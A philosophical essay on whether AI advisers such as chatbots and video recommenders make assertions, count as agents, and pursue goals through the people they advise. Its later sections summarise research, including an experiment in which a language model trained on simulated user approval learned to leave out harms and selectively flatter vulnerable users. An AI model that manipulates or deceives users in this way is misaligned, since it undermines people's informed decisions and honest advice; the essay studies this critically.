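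A machine would have to meet different conditions to give advice under each of these accounts. Reasons for seeing a doctor are valid no matter who points them out, so a machine might supply them without having any attitude toward the patient, but it can't invite trust in Hinchman's sense without one.

### Does a chatbot assert anything?

Philosophers writing about machine speech have mostly debated assertion rather than advice. The two are connected. For example, a chatbot's advice to see a doctor about chest tightness rests on its apparent assertion that chest tightness can be a sign of heart trouble.

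The case that chatbots make genuine assertions starts from how people use a chatbot's sentences. People draw conclusions from them, point out contradictions and demand reasons, and the chatbot responds with corrections or a defence. The philosopher Robert Brandom thought that this game of giving and asking for reasons was fundamental to language. As the dialogue researcher Piwek summarises it, a speaker who asserts that it is raining takes on commitments, including one not to assert that it isn't. A chatbot can often keep track of such commitments within a conversation.

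The main difficulty is that keeping track of a commitment may not be the same as having one. In *Conversations with Chatbots*, Connolly also sees a tension between how well chatbots converse and how they are built. Theories of conversation rely heavily on intention, belief and knowledge, but Connolly thinks the design of chatbots gives no good reason to credit them with these capacities. The evidence about language models' internal representations makes Connolly's claim too strong about belief, but it doesn't remove the doubt about intention.

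In *Chatting with Bots*, Williams and Bayne (2024) see merit on both sides and propose an intermediate category. They note that children learn to assert gradually, and they call the early stage proto-assertion. A two-year-old who says "doggy gone" tells her father something, and may be wrong, before she has any idea of being responsible for what she says. Williams and Bayne regard chatbots as proto-assertors too. The comparison is helpful, but the two fall short of full assertion in nearly opposite ways, since a chatbot has the grammar the child lacks but may lack her many wants. The child will also normally grow into someone who takes responsibility for her words, and it isn't clear that a chatbot will develop in a similar way.

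Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that current language models can't make assertions. On their account, an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe how things are, and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. A model that has only learned to continue text doesn't meet the first requirement. Further training for correctness may give its outputs that function, but they argue that the model still can't be sanctioned.

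Suppose the chatbot had told the woman that her chest tightness was nothing, and she had then had a heart attack. She could reproach it, and it would probably apologise, but it would lose nothing by apologising. A doctor in the same position could lose her patients' confidence and perhaps her job.

Users abandon chatbots that mislead them, and companies retrain models in response to complaints, so one might object that chatbots do face consequences. But losing users is a penalty for the company, and retraining could be mere repair, like recalibrating a thermometer. Retraining could be a sanction only if the model has wants or interests, and therefore something to lose. The requirement excludes a model that has none. If a model does have some, retraining might count as a sanction, and Butlin and Viebahn's conclusion would be less secure.

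Even if a chatbot asserts nothing itself, someone else might use it to assert something. When a recorded voice at a station announces that a train is cancelled, the railway company is making the assertion. Butlin and Viebahn accept that people can use AI systems to make such proxy assertions. Applying this idea to all chatbot output has the advantage of attributing every assertion to someone who can answer for it, usually the company that provides the chatbot.

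The company never formed a view about this woman's chest, whereas the railway knew which train it had cancelled before the recording played. An organisation can authorise a press officer to speak for it without knowing what she will say, but she is a speaker in her own right, who understands the questions and chooses the answers. If the chatbot resembles her, the proxy view still requires a machine speaker, which it was supposed to make unnecessary.

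Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, objects that speech creates commitments and entitlements between the particular people speaking to each other. If a friend promises to meet the woman at the hospital and doesn't come, the friend has let her down, and the friend's employer can't repair that by accepting responsibility. Likewise, a company may legally owe a user compensation without having been her partner in the conversation.

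The remaining possibility is that chatbot output only looks like speech. Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that it is literally meaningless but has meaning within a kind of make-believe. This make-believe is "prop-oriented", meaning that people use it to learn or communicate something about the real world. For example, a traveller who hears that Lecce is in the heel of Italy's boot learns where Lecce is, even though Italy is not literally a boot. On Mallory's view, people who treat chatbots as speakers can gain knowledge from them, much as they would from a scientific instrument. This explains how chatbots can inform us even if meaning requires a speaker's intentions.

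Mallory's theory is less convincing as a description of users. A woman who calls a taxi because a chatbot told her to see a doctor doesn't seem to be pretending that it told her. Anyone who talks about Italy's boot will admit that it isn't a boot, but many users would insist that the chatbot really did give them advice. Mallory could reply that these users no longer notice they are pretending, but then the theory describes how people ought to understand chatbots rather than how they do.

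In any case, chatbots help to shape what their users decide. Monti describes them as "linguistic machines" that perform communication without being communicative agents. Drawing on discourse ethics, the theory that norms should rest on dialogue aimed at mutual understanding, Monti raises the moral concern that this influence is not reciprocal, because chatbots have no such aim. Monti thinks making AI systems more explainable would only partly address this concern.

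### From a vibration to a reasoned answer

The four advisory systems differ enough that no single view of machine speech suits them all.

Suppose the collision warning makes the steering wheel vibrate. This can warn a driver without words, just as a passenger can by grabbing her arm. But the grooves that road builders cut along the edge of a motorway also make the wheel vibrate when a car drifts onto them, and nobody thinks the road is giving advice. The road builders are using the grooves to warn drivers. Similarly, the engineers who designed the collision warning decided in advance when the wheel should vibrate and what that should mean. The proxy view therefore fits this case well, and we don't need to treat the car itself as an adviser.

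The treatment recommender's ranked list, "1. Surgery, 2. Radiotherapy", could be a forecast of which patients live longer or a recommendation about what to do. A doctor could ask a colleague who wrote such a list which was meant, but with a program the doctor has to go by the label on the screen and what the designers and the hospital intend the list for.

If the program applies fixed rules from published guidelines, it passes on the advice of the committee that wrote them. Hinchman says that a person who relays someone else's advice without judging the matter herself may count as advising, but she isn't inviting anyone to trust her on whether the advice is right. If the program has instead learned its ranking from thousands of past cases, there may be no committee whose advice it passes on. The ranking is then more like a laboratory result, as in Mallory's comparison with instruments. It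 becomes advice when the doctor considers how much the patient dreads surgery and recommends one of the treatments to him.

The case that the video recommender gives advice is weaker. If a system that ranks videos by how likely a viewer is to watch them performs any speech act at all, it predicts what she will watch, which isn't the same as claiming that she should watch it. Advice must be presented as good for the person who receives it, and Habgood-Coote notes that an instruction which appeals only to the speaker's own goals isn't advice. If the platform puts the words "Recommended for you" above the row, the company is making a recommendation, and an insincere one if it chose the videos only to keep her watching. Austin would have classed such a recommendation with promises that the speaker doesn't intend to keep, which he called "abuses", meaning speech acts that a speaker does perform,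 but improperly.

Of the four, only the chatbot can plausibly be said to give advice itself. Suppose the woman objects that she was lifting boxes at the weekend. The chatbot answers that a strained muscle could explain the tightness, asks whether pressing on the spot makes it worse, and still advises her to see a doctor today because her answer couldn't rule out a heart problem. The reply addresses her objection, draws on her circumstances and leaves the decision to her. No engineer decided any part of this reply in advance, so the proxy view fits the chatbot much less well than it fits the vibration.

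How far this amounts to reasoning with her depends on what would change the chatbot's advice. The advice should change if she says a cardiologist examined her this morning and found the cause, but not if she only repeats that she doesn't want to go. A chatbot that changes its advice in both cases is responding to pressure rather than reasons. One that reliably changes it only in the first case does most of what an adviser does on Habgood-Coote's account, although a sceptic can still deny that it is thinking with her.

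Even then, the system falls short of what Hinchman describes unless it also cares how things go for her. It can produce the words "please trust me", but the evidence so far gives her no good reason to think it does so out of concern for her. She can weigh the reasons it offers and rely on it as far as its record of accuracy warrants, but she shouldn't take its word the way she takes her sister's.

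## Does it meet the minimal conditions for agency?

Whether an AI adviser has desires or cares about the person it advises matters for its agency only if agency requires a mind. Minimal accounts don't require one. They define agency by how a system interacts with its surroundings, so even a bacterium can count as an agent.

The loosest of these accounts come from computer science. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI defined an agent as anything we can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. By that definition a smoke alarm is an agent, and so are all four advisory systems, as long as a chime or a sentence on a screen counts as acting on the environment. The same year, the cognitive scientist Randall Beer proposed a stricter definition, in which an agent has a body, interacts with its environment continuously over a long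 period, and pursues "internal or external goals" by its own actions. Under this definition, a machine's goals can come from somebody else. A year later, Stan Franklin and Art Graesser reviewed the available definitions and concluded that an autonomous agent acts "in pursuit of its own agenda", which seems to exclude machines whose goals come from others. The dispute over AI advisers is largely about whether an agent's goals must be its own.

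### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde objected that most definitions of this kind explain agency in terms of action, perception or goals but leave those terms unexplained. They started from the idea these definitions share, "a system doing something by itself according to certain goals or norms" in some environment. This gives three conditions: the system must be distinct from its environment (individuality), it must be the one doing something (interactional asymmetry), and it must do it according to a norm (normativity).

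Barandiaran and colleagues' individuality condition requires an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, because an observer can draw a line around anything. We can call a table, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but they are one system only because we find it convenient to group them. Even the parts of a clock, which are physically attached, make up a clock only for someone who uses it to tell the time. And if every system needed an observer to mark it off, the observer would need another observer, and so on without end. A living cell marks itself off, because its metabolism produces the membrane that encloses the metabolism.

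Interactional asymmetry separates doing something from undergoing it. One might think that the agent is whichever side supplies the energy, but a gliding bird lets the wind carry it and still flies where it is going. Or one might look for statistical evidence that changes in the agent come before changes in its surroundings. That test would struggle to tell someone who falls off a cliff from someone who dives off it, since gravity governs nearly the whole descent in both cases. Barandiaran and colleagues settle for a weaker requirement. The agent must modulate its coupling with the environment, meaning that it changes the conditions under which the two affect each other. Let S be the state of the agent, E the state of the environment, and Q the set of conditions on their interaction:

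- dS/dt = F(S, E; Q)
- dE/dt = G(S, E; Q)
- Δp = H(S), where p is one of the conditions in Q

The first two lines are symmetrical, since each side changes in a way that depends on both. The third line, which holds only at certain times, breaks the symmetry because the agent's own state changes one of the conditions. For example, a diver at the edge of a cliff makes a few muscle movements and goes from solid ground into free fall. The diver causes that change, though the fall itself then follows from physics.

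Normativity rules out behaviour that comes from the system but isn't aimed at anything. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of her tremors, but they aren't actions, because she can't succeed or fail at them. Planets can't fail to obey the law of gravity either. An agent must be able to fail by its own standard, not just by an observer's. A cell has such a standard because it lasts only as long as it keeps rebuilding itself, so sugar is good for it and poison is bad for it whatever anyone thinks.

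Barandiaran and colleagues try out the conditions on five cases:

| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No |
| Cell undergoing passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if it benefits the cell |
| Person with Parkinson's tremors | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kitten whose mother warms it | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |

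Only the bacterium is an agent. The kitten needs the warmth, but the mother does the moving.

In the full definition, which combines the conditions, an agent is a self-sustaining organisation that regulates its coupling with the environment according to norms set by its own conditions of survival. A system is self-sustaining if it is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, supports at least one other, and would run down if cut off from the rest. These processes needn't be chemical. Barandiaran and colleagues mention patterns of brain activity and social habits, and Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that the three conditions make no reference to being alive. So an AI adviser doesn't fail the conditions simply because it isn't an organism.

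Longin also discusses a second account, by the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn, who in 2015 proposed autonomy and intelligent behaviour as two dimensions of agency. Autonomy here means acting without the direct intervention of other agents, which is close to operational autonomy. Behaviour is intelligent if it responds to the environment in a way that suits the system's internal goal, varies with the situation, and changes to suit the goal better.

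Longin considers the three conditions less demanding than Misselhorn's dimensions. That is true for a bacterium, which isn't very flexible, but the three conditions may be more demanding for machines. The chatbot does well on Misselhorn's dimensions because it composes its reply without help, takes account of the boxes the woman lifted at the weekend, and tries a different explanation if she doesn't follow the first. A treatment recommender with fixed rules does less well because it never revises them. The dimensions mostly measure how capably a system behaves, and a machine can behave very capably without producing itself or having anything at stake. Only Misselhorn's mention of an internal goal concerns whose standard the behaviour has to meet.

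### Two advisers, three tests

Longin argues that AI systems meet all three of the 2009 conditions. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply the same conditions to large language models and conclude that they are not autonomous agents. Since Barandiaran helped write the conditions, their conclusion is good evidence of how strictly he means them.

Longin argues that every AI system is an individual because it runs on particular hardware and consists of a finite number of lines of code, which separate it from its surroundings. He adds that the system is aware of its environment because it collects inputs and maps them to outputs. In *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Longin had made the stronger claim that a system programmed to interact with its environment must be able to distinguish itself from it.

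Neither reason is convincing. Nothing the treatment recommender does determines whether the library of guidelines, or the module that fetches laboratory values, is part of it or part of its environment. The hospital's IT department can draw the boundary either way, depending on whether it is planning a repair or negotiating a contract. Having inputs and outputs isn't enough either, because a pocket calculator has both and doesn't distinguish itself from anything.

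The chatbot's boundary is even less clear. Barandiaran and Almendros find several candidates for "the system": the text passing through the model as a matrix of numbers, the fixed operations that transform it, and the hardware, which works the same way whatever it is computing. None of these produces or maintains itself, so Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that a language model fails the condition. Dependence on people isn't enough to explain the failure, since a patient in intensive care depends on nurses and machines but her body still makes its own tissue.

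Longin says that AI systems meet the condition of interactional asymmetry because they actively pursue their tasks and expend energy on them. He presents energy use and statistical influence as two ways of meeting it, but Barandiaran and colleagues raised both ideas to show where they fail, using the examples of a gliding bird and a diver. Energy use also doesn't distinguish AI systems from appliances such as refrigerators.

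The chatbot comes closer to meeting the modulation condition than the recommender does. The recommender receives a patient's record and returns a ranking of treatments, which doesn't change how it receives the next record. A version that detected a missing kidney test and requested it before ranking the treatments would be a small step towards modulation. The chatbot routinely takes that step. When it asks the woman whether pressing on the sore spot makes the pain worse, it changes what information it gets next.

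Barandiaran and Almendros judge that language models partly meet this condition. A model does nothing until a prompt arrives, and it keeps no internal record of what it has processed. However, it adds each word it generates to its own input before generating the next, so it partly shapes what it responds to. Developers can strengthen this effect with stored memories, written plans, self-checks and access to other programs. Barandiaran and Almendros compare the result to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and steers himself with notes and photographs.

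Longin's case is weakest on normativity. He correctly reports that this condition requires a system to generate its own norms, but when he applies it to AI, he asks only whether an overall goal guides the system's functioning, not where that goal comes from. In the 2020 paper, he wrote that the condition "trivially holds" because engineers program every such system to minimise errors, maximise a reward or execute some function successfully. He acknowledged there that those who proposed the conditions were sceptical about applying them to artificial systems.

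*Defining Agency* ends by warning researchers not to treat a system as a model of agency if it only satisfies norms imposed from outside, such as by optimising an externally fixed function. That example is a fair description of how developers train a language model.

Longin's list is doubtful even as an account of what guides the chatbot. A language model minimises errors during training, but, as with the video recommender, a training target doesn't show what guides the system now. The rule-based recommender may never have minimised anything. That leaves only the goal of executing its function successfully, which even a kettle that switches itself off at boiling point has.

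Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that language models also fail this condition. A model does not have to act to keep existing, and the function it learned to optimise came from outside it. They describe its behaviour in two ways, neither of which makes it purposeful. It is "purpose-structured", because the model learned from texts that people wrote for their own purposes, and "purpose-bounded", because later training keeps it within limits that people accept.

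Their other evidence, that language models never realise their mistakes unless someone prompts them to look, is out of date. Models that work through a problem in writing before they answer often catch an error and go back without being told. But the argument doesn't need this claim, because a system can find mistakes unprompted by applying rules that aren't its own, as a spellchecker does.

### What makes a norm one's own?

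In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) also deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. They draw on the enactive approach, the view that minds arise from an organism's active dealings with its surroundings, and take their criteria for agency from Floridi and Sanders. Their main reason is that AI systems optimise objectives that someone set in advance, whereas a bacterium keeps adjusting itself to survive.

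"Specified in advance" is a poor way to draw this contrast. Natural selection set the bacterium's preference for sugar before that bacterium existed, and the bacterium can't revise it. If goals with an outside origin didn't count, the bacterium, the standard example of minimal agency, would not qualify as an agent.

Barandiaran and colleagues have a better answer. They accept that some norms, such as social norms, come from outside, but the individual must internalise them, and they suggest that succeeding or failing by those norms then has some effect on the individual. This helps with a question that Sebo's remark about human goals left open: what makes a goal one's own if its origin doesn't? On this view, a goal is one's own if failing at it makes a difference to oneself. A bacterium that keeps swimming the wrong way starves. But if the recommender puts surgery first for a patient who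 then dies on the operating table, the program runs exactly as it did before. The hospital may withdraw it, but only because the death matters to the hospital. A causal test might show that a system reliably adapts its behaviour to reach a goal without showing whether reaching it makes any difference to the system.

Engineers could give the recommender a stake, something it can lose. For example, the hospital could give it a budget of computing time that grows with every success and shrinks with every error, and switch the program off when the budget reaches zero. An enactivist can reply that this stake is detachable, because the recommender would rank treatments just as well without the budget, while a bacterium that didn't have to rebuild itself would no longer be a bacterium. I think that reply is right about life, but it is less clear why it should decide whether something is an agent.

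 People constantly act for aims that have nothing to do with staying alive, and a hunger striker acts against staying alive.

Barandiaran and Almendros deal with such cases by applying self-maintenance to a person's identity as well as her body. That identity consists of connected habits, interests and plans, and she maintains it by acting on them. The hunger striker preserves her identity while harming her body. This accounts for the human cases, but it also makes the condition easier to meet. A chatbot's manner sustains itself to some extent too, since each reply becomes part of the text that shapes the next one. Barandiaran and Almendros can answer that a person's habits change as she exercises them, while a conversation does not change the model. That answer works well for a chatbot that starts every conversation afresh, but less well for products that store notes on past conversations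 and consult them later.

The strict reading also has a gap, because Barandiaran and colleagues concede that the modeller often decides what counts as changing the conditions of an interaction and what counts as merely taking part in it. Agency then depends partly on the observer, which they wanted to avoid. In *Situated Agency*, McGann (2014) takes up their conditions and asks whether agency is an essential characteristic of certain systems or just something we ascribe to them. If we only ascribe it, Longin is as entitled as anyone else to ascribe goals to the recommender. But he is then using Russell and Norvig's broad definition, which covers "anything that can be viewed as" an agent, and the three conditions add little.

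The answer also depends heavily on one's theory of mind. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that language models comfortably count as agents for someone who thinks that having a mind consists in drawing inferences from internal representations of the world. Their own verdict comes from the embodied tradition, so a critic who rejects that tradition can also reject the verdict. But the critic can't cite the 2009 conditions, as originally written, in support of AI agency.

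### One class for a thermostat and a chatbot

If Longin's looser reading is right and AI advisers meet the minimal conditions for agency, so does a smart thermostat that learns when a household gets up and warms the house in time. The thermostat has its own casing and code. It expends energy, and by switching on the boiler it changes the temperature it measures next. A target of 20 degrees guides its functioning. Every reason Longin gives for counting the chatbot as an agent therefore applies to the thermostat, which also works all day without being prompted. On this reading, the thermostat, the collision warning, the treatment recommender, the video recommender and the chatbot would all belong to the same class as the bacterium.

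Classing an adviser as a minimal agent leaves out almost everything people want to know about it. The woman with chest tightness needs to know whether the chatbot would change its advice for a good reason and hold firm when she is merely reluctant. A doctor needs to know whether she can question the ranking, and a parent might ask whether the video recommender serves a child's interests or only keeps the child watching. The answers differ between systems, but all of these systems have the same minimal agency, so it can't explain the differences. This is the argument behind the bottom-up pressure to tighten the minimal account. In the 2020 paper, Longin complains that the broad notion "over-generates" agents and can't capture the difference we perceive between a humanoid robot and diagnostic software.

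Breadth alone is a minor fault in a definition. The word "animal" covers both sponges and chimpanzees, and zoologists add more specific terms to distinguish them rather than narrowing the word. Barandiaran and colleagues likewise call their definition minimal and allow further conditions for more complex kinds of agency.

Reading the minimal conditions this loosely is a problem when someone draws a conclusion from a system's meeting them. Longin's theoretical case for treating AI advisers as more than tools relies on their meeting these conditions. If a thermostat meets them for the same reasons, then either thermostats are also more than tools or meeting the conditions doesn't show that AI advisers are. Minimal agency on the loose reading also can't be what makes an adviser a candidate for blame, since nobody would consider blaming a thermostat for a cold bedroom.

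On the strict reading, neither the thermostat nor any of the four advisers is an agent. The minimal account then no longer counts too many machines as agents, but it is just as coarse, because it now groups the chatbot with the kettle. It also has the odd result that a bacterium is an agent while a system that can discuss a diagnosis isn't.

Barandiaran and Almendros distinguish actions, which the agent itself defines, from operations, which someone else defines by their end result. Summarising a patient's history is an action when a doctor does it and an operation when a chatbot does. They therefore class a language model as an automaton, but an unusual one, which they call an "interlocutor automaton". It can hold a conversation, and it stands between the user and an enormous body of human writing, like a library that talks. When the user treats it as a partner, the conversation becomes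 a real experience for her, even though she is the only agent in it. This category separates the chatbot from the collision warning and the rule-based recommender, neither of which can hold a conversation, without attributing agency to any of them.

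## Does an adviser pursue goals through the people it advises?

An adviser that only makes suggestions can still get things done if people follow them. A video recommender, for example, can fill a viewer's evening, but only through her clicks. This raises the question of whether it picks videos because of what they will lead her to do. Experiments can help answer this without first settling whether the system has a mind or a stake in the outcome.

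### A causal definition of agency

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would "adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world in a ...". A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation. The paper contrasts agents with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock would be the same size even if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit, however, would choose a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

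"Discovering Agents" gives the example of a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse finds the cheese with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.70 if it chooses right, and 0.30 if it chooses left. If somebody changed q to 0.1, these probabilities would swap, and a mouse that knew about the change would go left.

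In the formal version, a choice D is a decision aimed at an outcome W if both of these hold:

- The rule behind D responds to changes in how W comes about, even when W has no further effects.
- The rule behind D stops responding to those changes when D has no effects.

Requiring a response even when W has no further effects separates ends from means. The mouse would ignore the ice if the mouse's position didn't affect whether it got the cheese, so reaching the right-hand square is only a means. Requiring the response to disappear when D has no effects ensures that the mouse is adjusting because of what its choice does.

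A system can adapt to a change only if it has a chance to find out about it. Kenton and colleagues imagine putting the mouse in the same three squares many times, with a change that lasts long enough for the mouse to learn. Most machines adapt through retraining or redesign. If a heater began to cool the room, a thermostat would go on switching it on in the cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues treat most systems that learn from rewards the same way. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, because it no longer changes.

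### Two videos

Suppose a platform can show a viewer either video A or video B. If it shows her B, she will watch for less time today but return for longer tomorrow.

| Video | Minutes today | Minutes tomorrow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 8 | 15 | 23 |
| B, if it stopped changing tomorrow's viewing | 8 | 10 | 18 |

If engineers train a system to maximise today's viewing, it picks A. If they train it to maximise viewing over both days, it picks B, because B yields 23 minutes in total and A yields 20. If B stopped changing tomorrow's viewing, it would yield only 18 minutes, and the two-day system would switch to A after retraining. The today-only system would still pick A. So only the two-day system picks a video for its effect on tomorrow's viewing. If B increases that viewing by giving the viewer a taste for a new series, the two-day system changes her tastes as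 a means to more viewing.

The today-only system still pursues a goal, because it would switch to B if A kept her watching for only five minutes. A third system, trained to copy human experts' recommendations, would respond to neither change as long as the experts kept recommending the same videos. Its training process does adapt to one consequence, the score for matching the experts. If engineers began to reward mismatches, the system would learn to produce them.

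On this definition, a system is therefore an agent only with respect to a particular kind of consequence. If a recommender is called an agent, we also need to know whether that consequence is today's viewing, tomorrow's viewing or a training score. Kenton and colleagues similarly note that which variables count as decisions and goals depends on which ones the modeller includes.

The chatbot is a more complicated case because a user can tell it about a change mid-conversation, without any retraining. Suppose the woman with chest tightness mentions that she always does the opposite of what chatbots tell her. A system whose goal was to get her to a doctor would tell her to stay at home. An honest adviser would still tell her to go, perhaps with better reasons. The honest chatbot would not be an agent with respect to her visit, though it might be one with respect to her understanding of the risk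 if it rephrased a warning she had misread. An adviser ought to behave this way because the decision is hers.

### Does an agent have to keep learning?

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, also ties agency to learning from consequences but sets a different condition. On his view, an agent is something that has learned to respond selectively to its inputs, through a process that is sensitive to how its outputs affect later inputs and so its success over a series of steps. Systems that learn by reinforcement, meaning from rewards, can meet this condition, but systems that learn by supervision, meaning from examples with the right answers attached, can't. The image classifier AlexNet, for example, learned to label pictures of pandas, but its label for one picture didn't affect which picture came next.

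Butlin explains how reinforcement can produce behaviour that pays off later, using a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward it can expect after taking action a in situation s. After each step it adjusts the estimate in the direction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

where R is the immediate reward, Q(s′, a′) is the estimated value of the best action in the next situation, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Credit for a good result thus passes back to the earlier steps that led to it. In the example of the two videos, A is worth 10 + 10γ and B is worth 8 + 15γ, so B wins whenever γ is greater than 0.4. A single number chosen by an engineer can determine whether the system sacrifices viewing today to change the viewer's behaviour tomorrow.

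Butlin's account and the causal definition agree about the copying system and, for the most part, about the two-day system while it is still learning. They disagree about the other two cases:

| System | Kenton and colleagues | Butlin |
|---|---|---|
| Today-only, still learning | Agent with respect to today's viewing | Generally not an agent |
| Two-day, still learning | Agent with respect to both days' viewing | Agent, if it learns how today's video affects the situation it faces tomorrow |
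| Two-day, after learning has stopped | Generally not an agent | Still an agent |
| Copying experts | Not an agent with respect to viewing | Not an agent |

People disagree about a system that has stopped learning because they are asking different questions. The system's history is enough to explain why the viewer sees B tonight, since showing B in the past led to more viewing the next day. But predicting what the system will do once B loses that effect requires knowing whether it can still learn. A frozen recommender will keep showing B, much as a person may keep a habit that no longer does her any good.

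Other accounts do not depend on history. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) looks for a consistent way to interpret a machine's internal states as beliefs about a hidden environment that the machine is trying to influence. Even a machine without outputs can have such an interpretation, so this account can't show whether an adviser influences anybody. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) requires an agent to model what would happen if it acted differently. This is more demanding than the causal definition, because a recommender can learn by trial and error that B works without having a model of why.

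In 2022 Butlin argued that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during that training don't affect their later inputs. Developers now also train chatbots extensively by reinforcement, sometimes on tasks with many steps, and this training can meet his condition. The outcomes a chatbot learns to bring about then depend on what earns the reward. The user's reaction is a riskier target than working code, which is fairly harmless.

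### Advisers that learn from people's reactions

Much of the early evidence comes from simulations. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) built artificial users whose tastes changed with what they saw. They compared a recommender trained for long-term engagement with a short-sighted one, and used random recommendations to estimate how tastes would have drifted anyway. The long-term recommender drove users' tastes towards a single spot and did 35% worse than the short-sighted one on the researchers' measure of unwanted shifts. The short-sighted recommender pushed tastes in the same direction to a lesser degree, even though its training gave it no incentive to influence future tastes. A system can therefore change people without aiming to. Carroll and colleagues noted that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative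 influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Whether an adviser pursues goals through the people it advises is hard to measure because the same data fit different explanations. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) points out that when a recommender gets better at predicting its users, it may have learned what they like, the users may have changed, or the recommender may have taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective.

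*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) shows the difficulty in a field experiment on a short-video service. The service wanted people to watch less at night, so between 1 and 5 a.m. it boosted the ranking of clips in which celebrities told viewers to go to bed. A randomly chosen group got the boosted clips. Their late-night use rose by 14.75% and their overall use by 2.18% during the campaign week, and the increase lasted for weeks after the boost ended.

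Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some people too few celebrity videos to discover that they liked them. The campaign forced it to try showing more, people responded, and the recommender then showed them more of the same kind. If so, the system uncovered existing tastes rather than creating new ones. The experiment is still good evidence that a deployed recommender can change its policy when it gets new information about what its videos lead people to do. The evidence is stronger because the recommender moved towards more viewing when the people running the campaign wanted less.

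It is hard to remove a recommender's incentive to influence viewers. Tom Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding it for the clicks predicted by a model of the viewer's original opinions, so that it would gain nothing by changing those opinions. *Discovering Agents*, of which Everitt is also an author, points out that engineers commonly build such models from past clicks, which already reflect how people change in response to recommendations. If people came to react differently, the model's predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. On the causal definition, the system may therefore still be influencing the viewer's opinions in a goal-directed way.

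Chatbots can acquire the same incentive. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small language model on approval from simulated users. In one set-up, a user asked whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who went ahead had a good experience at first and rated the chatbot's later messages more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Because its reward depended on what the user did, this is a clear example of an adviser pursuing a goal through somebody else's decision.

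In another set-up, the users wanted to be told that their bad habits were fine. Even when only 2% of users would reward this, the chatbot learned to recognise them from hints in their background and encouraged them, while giving everybody else sensible advice. Extra safety training had limited success, and filtering out bad conversations sometimes led to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues concede that the smoking scenario is unrealistic, and another language model played the users. The experiment therefore shows what training on approval can produce, but is weak evidence of how often commercial chatbots behave this way.

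Systems that adapt to each user might make the problem worse. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns that they could slowly shift people's preferences in commercially or politically useful directions while appearing to serve their wishes. The paper argues that this could happen but does not report observing it.

### Agents that people don't recognise

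Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, argues that video recommenders are risky partly because nobody thinks of them as agents. He rates a system on eight properties, which make up its agential profile, instead of asking whether it is an agent. He rates a recommender trained to maximise viewing time high on goal-directedness and on how well its parts work together, and fairly high on learning and flexibility. It rates lower on autonomy, because it only reacts to users, and on coordinating its actions over time. It rates very low on embodiment and on reflecting about its own goals.

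Crook cites research suggesting that people recognise agents mainly by their bodies, self-started movement, visible pursuit of goals and continuity over time. A recommender shows few of these signs. But flexibility, fast learning and effective pursuit of goals also make an agent hard to deal with, and none of these has to be visible. A runner who meets a growling dog slows down and may change her route, but a viewer gets no such warning when her recommender works against her plan to sleep by eleven.

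For an agential profile to help explain a harm, Crook requires four things:

1. The person comes to harm by acting against her own considered goals while using the system.
2. The system behaves as if it were maximising something that depends on her acting against those goals.
3. The harm would have been absent or milder if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities.
4. The harm would have been absent or milder if she had recognised the system as an agent.

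He thinks digital addiction plausibly meets all four. Many people report spending more time on these platforms than they would like, and the platforms' advertising income depends on their attention. But an increase in viewing time doesn't necessarily mean the system works against the user, who may be glad of it. If video B interests the viewer in a language course she had always meant to take, the two-day system helps her, even though it can work against another viewer.

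For the third requirement, Crook cites studies linking recommenders and personalisation to excessive use. The field experiment on sleep reminders adds some support, since late-night viewing stayed higher after the recommender had adapted, though higher viewing is not the same as addiction. Crook admits that the evidence for the fourth is weaker. He relies on studies in which people reacted differently to a system depending on how the researchers described it. Those studies don't show that viewers who recognised an agent would stop watching, and a person can know that an app aims to keep her watching all evening and still keep watching. Crook suggests that if recognition does help, the law could require platforms to tell people they are dealing with a partly agent-like system.

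### Can engineers build an adviser without goals?

One response to these risks is to build advisers that aren't agents. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this for very advanced AI under the name "tool AI". His model was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. A tool would calculate which action best achieves some goal, as an agent would, but report that action instead of carrying it out. It would also report the likely consequences and the alternatives, so that a person could decide.

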